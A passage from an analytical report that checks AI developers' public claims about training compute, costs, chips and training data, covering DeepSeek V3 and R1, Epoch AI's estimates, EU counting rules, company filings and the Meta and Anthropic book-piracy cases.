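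DeepSeek could therefore have reached its reported total without running its chips far more efficiently than Meta did. Nearly all the saving comes from activating fewer parameters per token. Outsiders can check this part of the report because DeepSeek released the model. Epoch AI used the sizes in V3's public configuration file to calculate that the experts contain about 653 billion parameters, which fits the reported total of 671 billion. Outsiders can't check the number of training tokens in a comparable way.

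*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicted a figure close to DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, but some of the agreement may be luck, so it is weaker support for the reported figure than it first appears. The paper assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on texts of 32,000 tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company extended the model to that length only after pretraining, in a stage that took 119,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours.

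### What this test misses

If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.33 million GPU-hours and reported half of each figure, the calculated utilisation would still be 23%, because the calculation divides tokens by GPU-hours. The test checks only the ratio between the two figures, so a developer could understate both by a factor of ten and still pass.

A developer could even understate the hours alone, within limits. If DeepSeek had reported 1.2 million hours, the implied utilisation would have been 51%, which is good but believable. If the true figure had been 5.3 million hours, at 11% utilisation, reporting half of that would have made an inefficient run look normal.

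The arithmetic also can't identify which of two similar chips a developer used. DeepSeek's figures for the H800 imply the same 16-bit peak that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, so replacing "H800" with "H100" in DeepSeek's report would not change the calculated utilisation. The main difference between the chips is that H800s exchange data with each other more slowly. American companies could not legally export H100s to China. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, American officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the export controls, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

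A model's performance gives some independent evidence of its training compute, since more compute usually produces a better model. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures because V3 performed much better than Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute. Epoch AI attributed the gap to V3's better design and perhaps better data. That explanation is reasonable, but performance alone can't rule out that DeepSeek understated its training tokens and GPU hours, which would also make V3 look unusually efficient.

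### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's next model, R1, provided a rare test of an outside estimate. DeepSeek started with the V3 base model and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason through problems before answering. When it released R1 in January 2025, it didn't state what this extra training had cost. Epoch AI estimated the compute for the first and main stage, which produced a model called R1-Zero, as:

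steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × 37 billion × 8

Epoch AI used 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. It allowed 4 for generating each token, twice the normal amount, because V3's form of attention requires a lot of compute during generation. It added 4 more for the backward pass.

Epoch AI took about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer from graphs in DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek didn't report the number of questions or answers there, so Epoch AI used 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. This gave about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $1 million if the chips were used as efficiently as in pretraining. A second stage of reinforcement learning could have doubled the cost, but the assumed number of questions might have been twice the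 real one, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published its training cost for R1 with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the cost was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Readers can recalculate the $294,000 from the hours DeepSeek reported on a cluster of 512 H800 chips and its assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

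| Stage | Calculation | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 512 chips × 198 hours | 101,376 | $202,752 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | Reported as a total | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 chips × 80 hours | 40,960 | $81,920 |
| Total | | 147,336 | $294,672 |

DeepSeek rounded the hours to 147,000, which gives exactly $294,000. It described the R1 stage as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", although four days is 96 hours. Using 96 hours would add about $16,000 to the total.

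Some press accounts give inconsistent figures. The Reuters report on CTV News gave the cost as $294,000 but described the training as a total of 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost only about $82,000. The report left out the 198 hours for R1-Zero. A reader who checked the arithmetic might have wrongly suspected DeepSeek of an error.

### Why the R1 estimate was wrong

Epoch AI's $1 million estimate was about 3.4 times too high, which seems respectable given how little DeepSeek had published. Its compute estimate was much less accurate. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, while Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. Training took 10,400 steps, not the 8,000 Epoch AI had assumed, but the model still wrote only about 5.3 million answers, compared with 524 million in the estimate.

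With the correct numbers and Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer, its formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate. Even if the answers were twice as long on average, the original estimate would be tens of times too high.

At the 23% utilisation Epoch AI assumed, this much smaller amount of compute would have taken about 5,000 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000. DeepSeek reported 101,000 GPU-hours and $202,000 for this stage, so utilisation must have been closer to 1%. Epoch AI had rejected this possibility, arguing that even 5% would be unrealistically low. Its final figure was fairly close because it had greatly overestimated both the number of answers and the chips' utilisation, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

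Such low utilisation could plausibly occur without misreporting if most of the chips spent much of their time idle, waiting for a few very long answers to finish. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model wrote its answers in batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 training steps. The whole run therefore needed 650 batches, and in 198 hours each batch would have taken about 18 minutes. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run, and up to 65,536 later. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI used in its own calculation, the longest answers would take 11 to 22 minutes.

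DeepSeek's reported hours are therefore believable, but no one could have predicted them by arithmetic alone. Peer review adds some reassurance, since the reviewers asked DeepSeek to clarify technical details. However, reviewers normally read a manuscript and don't inspect a company's computer logs, so the $294,000 figure is still self-reported.

The same disclosure shows errors in two guesses about how much data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 and to train smaller models to imitate it. DeepSeek reported 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI had guessed 6.4 billion, which was about 50% too high. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* assumed 600 million, about a seventh of the reported total. That paper came out in 2026, after DeepSeek had published the average length, so the error was avoidable.

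### An earlier estimate that was 88 times too high

The best-known correction of this kind concerns energy. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the energy Google had used to find a model design called the Evolved Transformer. Google had found it through architecture search, in which software trains many candidate designs and keeps the best. They took the number of training steps from Google's paper, converted it to hours on Nvidia chips, and assumed a typical data centre and the average American electricity mix. Their estimate was about 656 megawatt-hours and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly the lifetime emissions of five cars, a comparison that became widely known.

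Two years later, Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, recalculated the figure from the company's records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). They found that the search had used about 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the original estimate was 88 times too high. Google's more efficient chips and data centre accounted for a factor of about five. The remaining factor of about 19 arose because Strubell and colleagues had wrongly assumed that Google tested the candidate designs on the full-sized model, when it had used a much smaller version.

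The outside researchers multiplied correctly, but Google's paper had not made the size of the search models clear enough for them to get the estimate right. Similarly, in the R1 case, Epoch AI had a sensible formula but lacked a basic fact about the training. Google made the correction and had an interest in a lower number, and the public can't inspect the records behind it. However, Google's explanation was specific enough for other researchers to see where the original estimate had gone wrong.

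### Epoch AI's error ranges

If a developer reports a model's compute directly, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess about utilisation. If neither method is possible, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It excludes these score-based estimates from studies of how compute affects performance, since the reasoning would be circular.

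A worked example shows how many assumptions a hardware estimate can contain. OpenAI stated that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of time on one type of Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, which gives a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If the utilisation was really 50%, the true figure would be two thirds higher.

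The database gives each entry one of three confidence labels. Each label corresponds to a range that Epoch AI expects to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only utilisation is uncertain |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Something important is missing, such as the number format |
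| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Even the training time or the chips are partly guesswork |

GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about its training. The ranges apply to database entries, not newsletter articles, but they give a sense of scale. Epoch AI's dollar estimate for R1 would have fallen just outside the "Confident" range, and its compute estimate would probably have fallen outside even the "Speculative" range.

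Epoch AI can also label a figure "Confident" without verifying the developer's statement. It treats directly reported figures as having "little room for error", so a developer's false figure would get the same label as an accurate one. The ranges describe uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates, largely on the assumption that the sources are honest.

### The EU's counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use either the hardware method or the architecture method. In the hardware method, a provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. In the architecture method, it multiplies the number of forward and backward passes by the operations in each. For some large dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token), the guidelines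 offer 6 × parameters × tokens as a shortcut.

The guidelines define "large" oddly, requiring the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. This excludes almost nothing, since a model with a billion parameters would pass easily even with a context of a million tokens. The usual rule compares the context with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than its parameter count.

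For most models, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. They must also count other compute when deciding whether a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold.

| Counts towards the threshold | Does not need to be counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
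| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But if it trains a huge teacher model and distils it into a smaller one, it can leave the teacher's training out of the smaller model's total. Two models with similar abilities could therefore have very different official figures.

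These exclusions are hard to apply with the hardware method. Erben and colleagues point out that when several programs share a chip, the usual monitoring tools can't separate their utilisation. If a provider tests a model on the same chips that are training it, it can't tell from the logs how much of the work to exclude. They still recommend the hardware method for regulators, because it is simple, covers any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, but as an outsider it has to guess at utilisation, whereas a regulator can demand the figure.

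Providers may choose any method if they judge their estimate to be accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. This margin matters near the threshold, where a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The margin would cover all three ways of counting V3's compute, but not every reasonable guess about utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true utilisation was 30%, at the lower end of Epoch AI's normal range, the true compute would be 40% below the estimate.

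Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They chose such a high threshold because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraudulent reporting. A provider that understated its compute by a factor of three would be far outside the 30% margin but might still pass this test.

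Another suggested check is to compare the reported compute with the energy used in training. This helps only if someone measured the energy. Epoch AI's formula estimates power use by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws, then adding allowances for servers and cooling. For 2,048 chips at 700 watts each, it gives about 2.8 megawatts. If the developer misreported its chips, this estimate would be wrong too, but it would still match the reported compute. An electricity company's meter readings would be an independent record to check against, provided the regulator knew which data centre to ask about and what else was running there.

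## What does a reported training cost leave out?

A developer's reported training cost can be accurate but far below the full cost of developing the model. Most published figures cover only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. At three companies that Epoch AI has studied, final runs accounted for about 10% to 23% of spending on computing for research and development (R&D).

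### Costs outside the final run

DeepSeek stated that its $5.576 million figure for V3 covered only the model's "official training" and left out earlier research and experiments. Many readers missed this caveat. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a researcher on the OLMo models, criticised people for treating the figure as the full cost, but mentioned the caveat only in a later edit, after someone pointed it out.

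Experiments are probably the largest computing cost that a reported figure leaves out. Before a long training run, developers test ideas by training many small models. Interconnects guessed that DeepSeek's pretraining experiments took two to four times as much compute as the reported total. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, those experiments would have cost $11 million to $22 million, and the final run would be a fifth to a third of the combined cost. Post-training also takes many attempts. Tülu 3's developers fine-tuned about 1,000 versions of that open model before settling on a method, and only one of those runs would count as final.

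Developers pay for some training runs that fail because of faulty chips or software, and for others that produce complete models they never release. They rarely mention these runs when they report on a model that succeeded.

Synthetic data (training text written by a model) adds two more costs. DeepSeek used an early version of R1 to write some of V3's data, so it had to pay to train that version and then to run it.

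Staff can cost more than the final run. The V3 report has 139 technical authors, and Interconnects estimated that a team of that size could easily cost over $10 million a year, nearly twice the reported training cost.

The cost of chips depends on whether the developer rents or buys them. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 assumes that it rents them. Interconnects gives a market price of $30,000 for an H100, which is similar to DeepSeek's H800s. At that price, the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster would cost about $61 million to buy, before servers, networking and electricity. Training V3 used them for about 57 days. If the chips last four years, V3's share of the purchase price is about $2.4 million, so $5.6 million is a believable cost for using them. But a competitor without chips could not buy the same cluster for that amount.

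### MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI

To list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had to publish detailed accounts, including their spending on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of each company's final training runs. They then compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

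| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | About $5 billion (estimated) | $141 million (disclosed) | $216 million (disclosed) |
| Final runs as a share of it (estimated) | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each released model's training compute, mostly taken from Epoch AI's database, to GPU-hours and multiplying by a rental price. They did not know the utilisation or the price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Most of the utilisation values for pretraining were between 15% and 35%, and most of the prices were between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour. Within those ranges, a training run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s could cost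 between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Market conditions would affect all of a company's models, so each repetition used the same price for all of them. Errors in the price therefore don't average out across models.

They also had to decide which models the spending had paid for. They assumed that companies spend the money about three months before a release, so they compared Z.ai's spending up to June 2025 with the models it released up to September. The timing matters because spending was growing quickly. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI put Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would be about 85% of the twelve-month total. If much of that paid for models released after September, the 12.3% is too low because it leaves out those models' final runs.

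Other problems affect the individual companies:

- MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that its final run cost $18 million, but the plausible range was $5 million to $51 million. They described this as about 40% of MiniMax's training total, although $18 million is 56% of the $32 million implied by their own ratio.
- Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low for the rest of the company, because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the R&D total.
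- Z.ai's $216 million covers only fees to outside computing suppliers. Z.ai also owns some hardware, so its true R&D cost was higher and the final runs' share of it was lower.
- Epoch AI's separate breakdown gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. That is more than the $141 million for the twelve months that include them, so the two figures can't both be right on the same definition.

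The article also gives inconsistent figures for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero implied about 1%, so even the lower range may be too high for some models. Lower utilisation would make the final runs more expensive.

Even so, the conclusion that final runs account for less than half of R&D compute spending looks sound. To reach half, they would have to cost more than twice the central estimate at MiniMax and four times the estimate at Z.ai. The differences between the companies are much less certain. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

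Denain and Wu considered whether companies that trail the leaders spend proportionally less on experiments because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. If the idea is right, even a trailing company's complete accounts would understate what it took to develop its model, because competitors had paid for some of the experiments.

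According to Epoch AI's breakdown of the accounts, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, nearly three times the estimated cost of a full year's final runs. That figure includes employees who did not work on training, but even a third of it would be close to the estimated cost of the final runs.

### Newer accounts from American companies

Anthropic published its own listing document in October 2026. It reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. That split is Anthropic's estimate, and it doesn't separate final training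 runs from experiments.

The filing also allows a rough check on Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D. Subtracting the $2.334 billion Anthropic has since reported for the first half of that year leaves about $4.5 billion for the second. That falls between the first-half figures for 2025 and 2026, as it should if spending was rising steadily.

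Applying Denain and Wu's calculation to Anthropic would require great care with dates. According to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, moving the spending period by three months changes the total by about 40%.

Reported training costs can also depend on whether a company rents or buys its chips. A company normally records rent as a cost when it uses the chips, but spreads the price of purchased chips over several years, so two companies could do the same training in the same year and report different costs. Anthropic has mostly rented its computing, and its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, it now plans to buy chips in some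 cases. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70% is non-cancellable, so it must pay for that capacity even if the chips sit idle. A calculation based on the GPU-hours used in training would miss the idle time.

Listing documents are still self-reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. Auditors normally examine a company's financial statements, and investors can sue over false ones, so the total computing cost is better evidence than a number in a model card. The split of that cost between R&D and serving customers deserves more caution. A company selling shares has a reason to classify borderline costs as R&D, because its product then looks more profitable. This would also make final training runs look like a smaller share of R&D.

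A supplier's accounts can provide a more independent check. According to Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's filing was the first to disclose a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month for computing. Anthropic's filing later listed SpaceX as a supplier. If both companies report the same payments, an error by either is easier to spot. But the supplier's accounts show only what the customer paid, not whether it used the chips for a final training run, an experiment or ordinary chatbot traffic.

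OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and by late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the listing in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, the best evidence is its leaked audited accounts, which show that it spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion went to R&D, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). That amount covers all R&D, so it can't simply replace the $5 billion compute estimate for 2024. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*), but that doesn't show how much of the computing was for research.

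### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $1.6 billion

The best-known dispute over a training cost is partly about which expenses to count. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. The article called the widely quoted training cost of $6 million "wrong" and compared it to treating one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

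DeepSeek's $5.6 million is an estimate of the rent for the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3, while SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion is an estimate of the price of every server available to DeepSeek. DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two companies used them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as training. SemiAnalysis believed they had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Running that many chips for a year gives 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's reported training would take about 0.6% of them, so both estimates could be correct.

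Patel and colleagues were right that DeepSeek needed far more than $6 million to develop V3, but they mistakenly said that figure covered only pretraining. It also included about $248,000 for extending the model's context length and for post-training. Their own figure of $1.6 billion is also uncertain, because they based it on their own analysis rather than DeepSeek's accounts. They were "confident" only that DeepSeek's hardware spending was well above $500 million.

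Neither amount is the cost of developing V3, which would include its experiments, data and staff but not the chips High-Flyer used for trading. Outside estimates range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek could narrow that range by publishing the GPU-hours it spent on V3's experiments.

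The $294,000 reported for R1 is also incomplete. It excludes the cost of the V3 base model, and adding that cost would still leave out the experiments for both models.

### Which chips a developer used

The choice of chip affects the cost and legality of training. A Chinese developer that used chips restricted by export controls has a reason not to disclose them. Z.ai has a further reason for caution because the US Commerce Department put it on a blacklist in 2025, which makes such chips harder for it to obtain (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Developers may also withhold the name of a chip for ordinary commercial reasons, so its omission is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

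DeepSeek's $294,000 figure also leaves out an experiment on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. DeepSeek reported training V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the figure includes only H800 time. In its later paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had also used A100s to prepare for the work with a smaller model. This does not in itself show that it breached the restrictions, since Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the restrictions began.

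The more serious allegation is that DeepSeek had access to H100s. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that it had access to about 10,000 of them, along with about 10,000 H800s. American officials made a similar allegation that June, and Nvidia responded that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s. The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed the H800s were delivered before the restrictions took effect. Nvidia has sales records that outsiders lack, but it also has an interest in showing that its customers followed the rules.

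These statements don't necessarily conflict. DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on lawfully acquired H800s and used H100s for other work. Nvidia's answer supports DeepSeek's account of the chips in its papers, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had no others. A list of DeepSeek's chips wouldn't show which ones trained V3 and R1 unless it came with records of which machines ran each training job.

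Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the first R1 paper because the number would show it had more chips than it had publicly implied. Eight months later, DeepSeek reported that the training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of V3's total, on a cluster of 512 chips. DeepSeek could have understated that figure, but it gives the theory little support, because a company with 2,048 H800s would not have needed a hidden cluster to do that much training.

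For developers that rent computing power, the cloud provider may have the best record. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Denain and Wu assumed that MiniMax and Z.ai had both used H800s. An invoice could show which chip was used and the actual price per hour, the other large unknown in their estimate.

### Rules for what to count

The European Commission's guidelines come closest to a binding rule on what a training figure should include, although they cover compute, not money. The table compares them with DeepSeek's figure for V3 and with what company accounts normally include.

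| Cost | DeepSeek's V3 figure | EU threshold count | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, including post-training | Included | Included | Included in total computing costs |
| Experiments, including failed ones | Excluded | Excluded | Included in total computing costs |
| Generating synthetic data | Not stated | Included unless the data is publicly accessible | Included in total computing costs |
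| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Excluded | Included in total computing costs |
| Staff | Excluded | Not applicable | Included |
| Buying chips | Replaced by an assumed rent | Not applicable | Included, spread over several years |

Company accounts have the widest coverage, but they combine the costs of all the company's models, so readers can't work out what any one model cost. A cost report would be much easier to interpret if the developer gave a separate amount for each row, or at least said which rows it left out. That would also leave less room for the "creative compliance" that Casper and colleagues expect under loose rules.

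Developers could also report how they divide compute across the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing these figures regularly, along with two other measures. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and that R&D done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week may be unrepresentative, particularly if a large training run starts or ends during it. The percentages also depend on how Anthropic classifies each job. An experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable could reasonably count as either safety or capabilities work, and reclassifying a few large jobs could double the safety estimate.

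Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures. They could check how individual jobs are classified, which investors can't do from the published accounts. They could also separate final runs from experiments, if Anthropic agreed to report the two amounts.

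## Do descriptions of training data match the data used?

Court records show that Meta and Anthropic downloaded pirated books in bulk and trained models on some of them. Both companies had told the public that their training data was wholly or partly "publicly available", a phrase so vague that it is rarely false. Developers can also unknowingly pass on errors, because the public datasets they use often have wrong or missing descriptions.

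### What Meta wrote

Meta gave the most detail about its first Llama model. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported training it "using publicly available datasets exclusively". They criticised other developers for undocumented entries such as "Books – 2TB" and named their own sources, including Books3, part of a larger public dataset called The Pile. Books3 and Project Gutenberg's books together made up 4.5% of the training mix, and the model was trained on them about twice.

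Books3 contains nearly 200,000 books from pirate sources, most of them published in the previous 20 years, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). Touvron and colleagues did not mention this. Their wording suggests a difference between their book sources, since they described the Gutenberg books as "in the public domain" but The Pile only as "publicly available". They also used only code from projects with one of three permissive licences, but described no such limit for books.

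Meta's later descriptions were shorter. *Llama 2* (2023) describes "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excludes data from Meta's own products, but does not list its sources. When Meta (2024) announced Llama 3, it said the model's 15 trillion tokens "were all collected from publicly available sources".

### What the Meta case established

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out the facts. The order is stronger evidence than a complaint or a news report because the two sides agreed on most of those facts.

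Meta trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on Books3. In October 2022 it also downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that offers books and papers for free regardless of copyright. At first Meta only wanted to test whether such books would improve its models, and planned to license them if they did. It approached several publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The talks went badly, partly because authors rather than publishers usually held the necessary rights. In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. In early 2024 it downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

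Chhabria wrote that Meta added the downloaded books to the datasets it used to train Llama, but he did not specify which versions were trained on books from LibGen or Anna's Archive. His list of sources for Llama 1 and 2 doesn't include LibGen, which suggests that those books went into Llama 3 or later models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats it as public knowledge that Meta also used Books3 for Llama 3.

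The main factual dispute is about uploading. Meta got the libraries by torrenting, in which a computer collects small pieces of a file from many other users and may send pieces to others at the same time. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the computers from sharing files after they finished downloading, but it apparently didn't stop them from sharing during the download. The authors argue that Meta must therefore have distributed some pirated books. Meta replies that this wouldn't prove it had distributed their books.

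In June 2025 Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, but only because the authors suing the company had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The authors have since asked him to let them appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Their claim about uploading is still pending.

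### New evidence about Meta in 2026

Even statements made during a lawsuit can give the wrong impression. In January 2025, Judge Chhabria let the authors suing Meta add claims that it had torrented. He found that they had not waited too long, noting that an earlier reference in the case had indicated that Meta was not torrenting, according to *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) on PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies.

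Meta's own records also appear to be incomplete. In August 2026 a witness testified on the company's behalf about torrenting, and Meta made parts of the transcript public in October. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises the testimony:

- The leaders of Meta's research group FAIR decided to use LibGen, but Meta does not know which individuals approved it.
- One engineer directly downloaded about 7 million LibGen files in 2023.
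- As of January 2025, Meta's data catalogue listed Anna's Archive as approved for Llama 4. Approval doesn't show that Meta trained the model on it.
- Meta does not know how much data it uploaded. Its expert will estimate the amount from Amazon cloud bills and server logs.

Amazon's bills may therefore help to settle a question that Meta's staff can't answer from memory.

On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent the two libraries. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that no longer exists, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

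Meta and the plaintiffs suing it still disagree about how it obtained Books3. Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* reports that in August, Meta told one of the publishers suing it that it didn't believe it had torrented Books3. A former Meta researcher then testified that he had torrented The Pile, which includes Books3. The plaintiffs say he did this while working at Meta. Meta says he could not remember when he did it, and that it could have been for himself or another employer. He deleted his copy about a year ago, citing "all this litigation". The plaintiffs are still waiting for some of the command histories from Meta's servers, which would show which files Meta requested. Meta says it is searching its backups and has no reason to think that anyone deleted the histories.

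The list of related cases is still growing. Van der Sar reports that publishers including Elsevier, Hachette and Macmillan joined it in October. Chhabria took over three more authors' cases on 28 October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). Textbook authors have also proposed a class action, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*. These newer complaints are still allegations. The first trial among the related cases, brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due in spring 2027.

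### What Anthropic wrote and what its case established

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, a model card from March 2024, describes the training data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet", plus non-public data from third parties, data from paid contractors and data Anthropic generated itself. It states that Anthropic's web crawler does not enter password-protected pages and that the company conducts "diligence on the data that we use". The passage on training data doesn't mention books.

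In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over pirated copies of their books. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic got them. In early 2021, one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen, a shadow library, and in July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, a copy of another shadow library. Alsup wrote that Anthropic knew all three collections were pirated. According to the *Order on Class Certification* in the same case, the founder messaged colleagues "just in time!" when the mirror became available.

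For legal reasons, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, but it kept the files. From 2024 it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. The scanning started too late to supply Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, so any complete books in that model's training data probably came from elsewhere.

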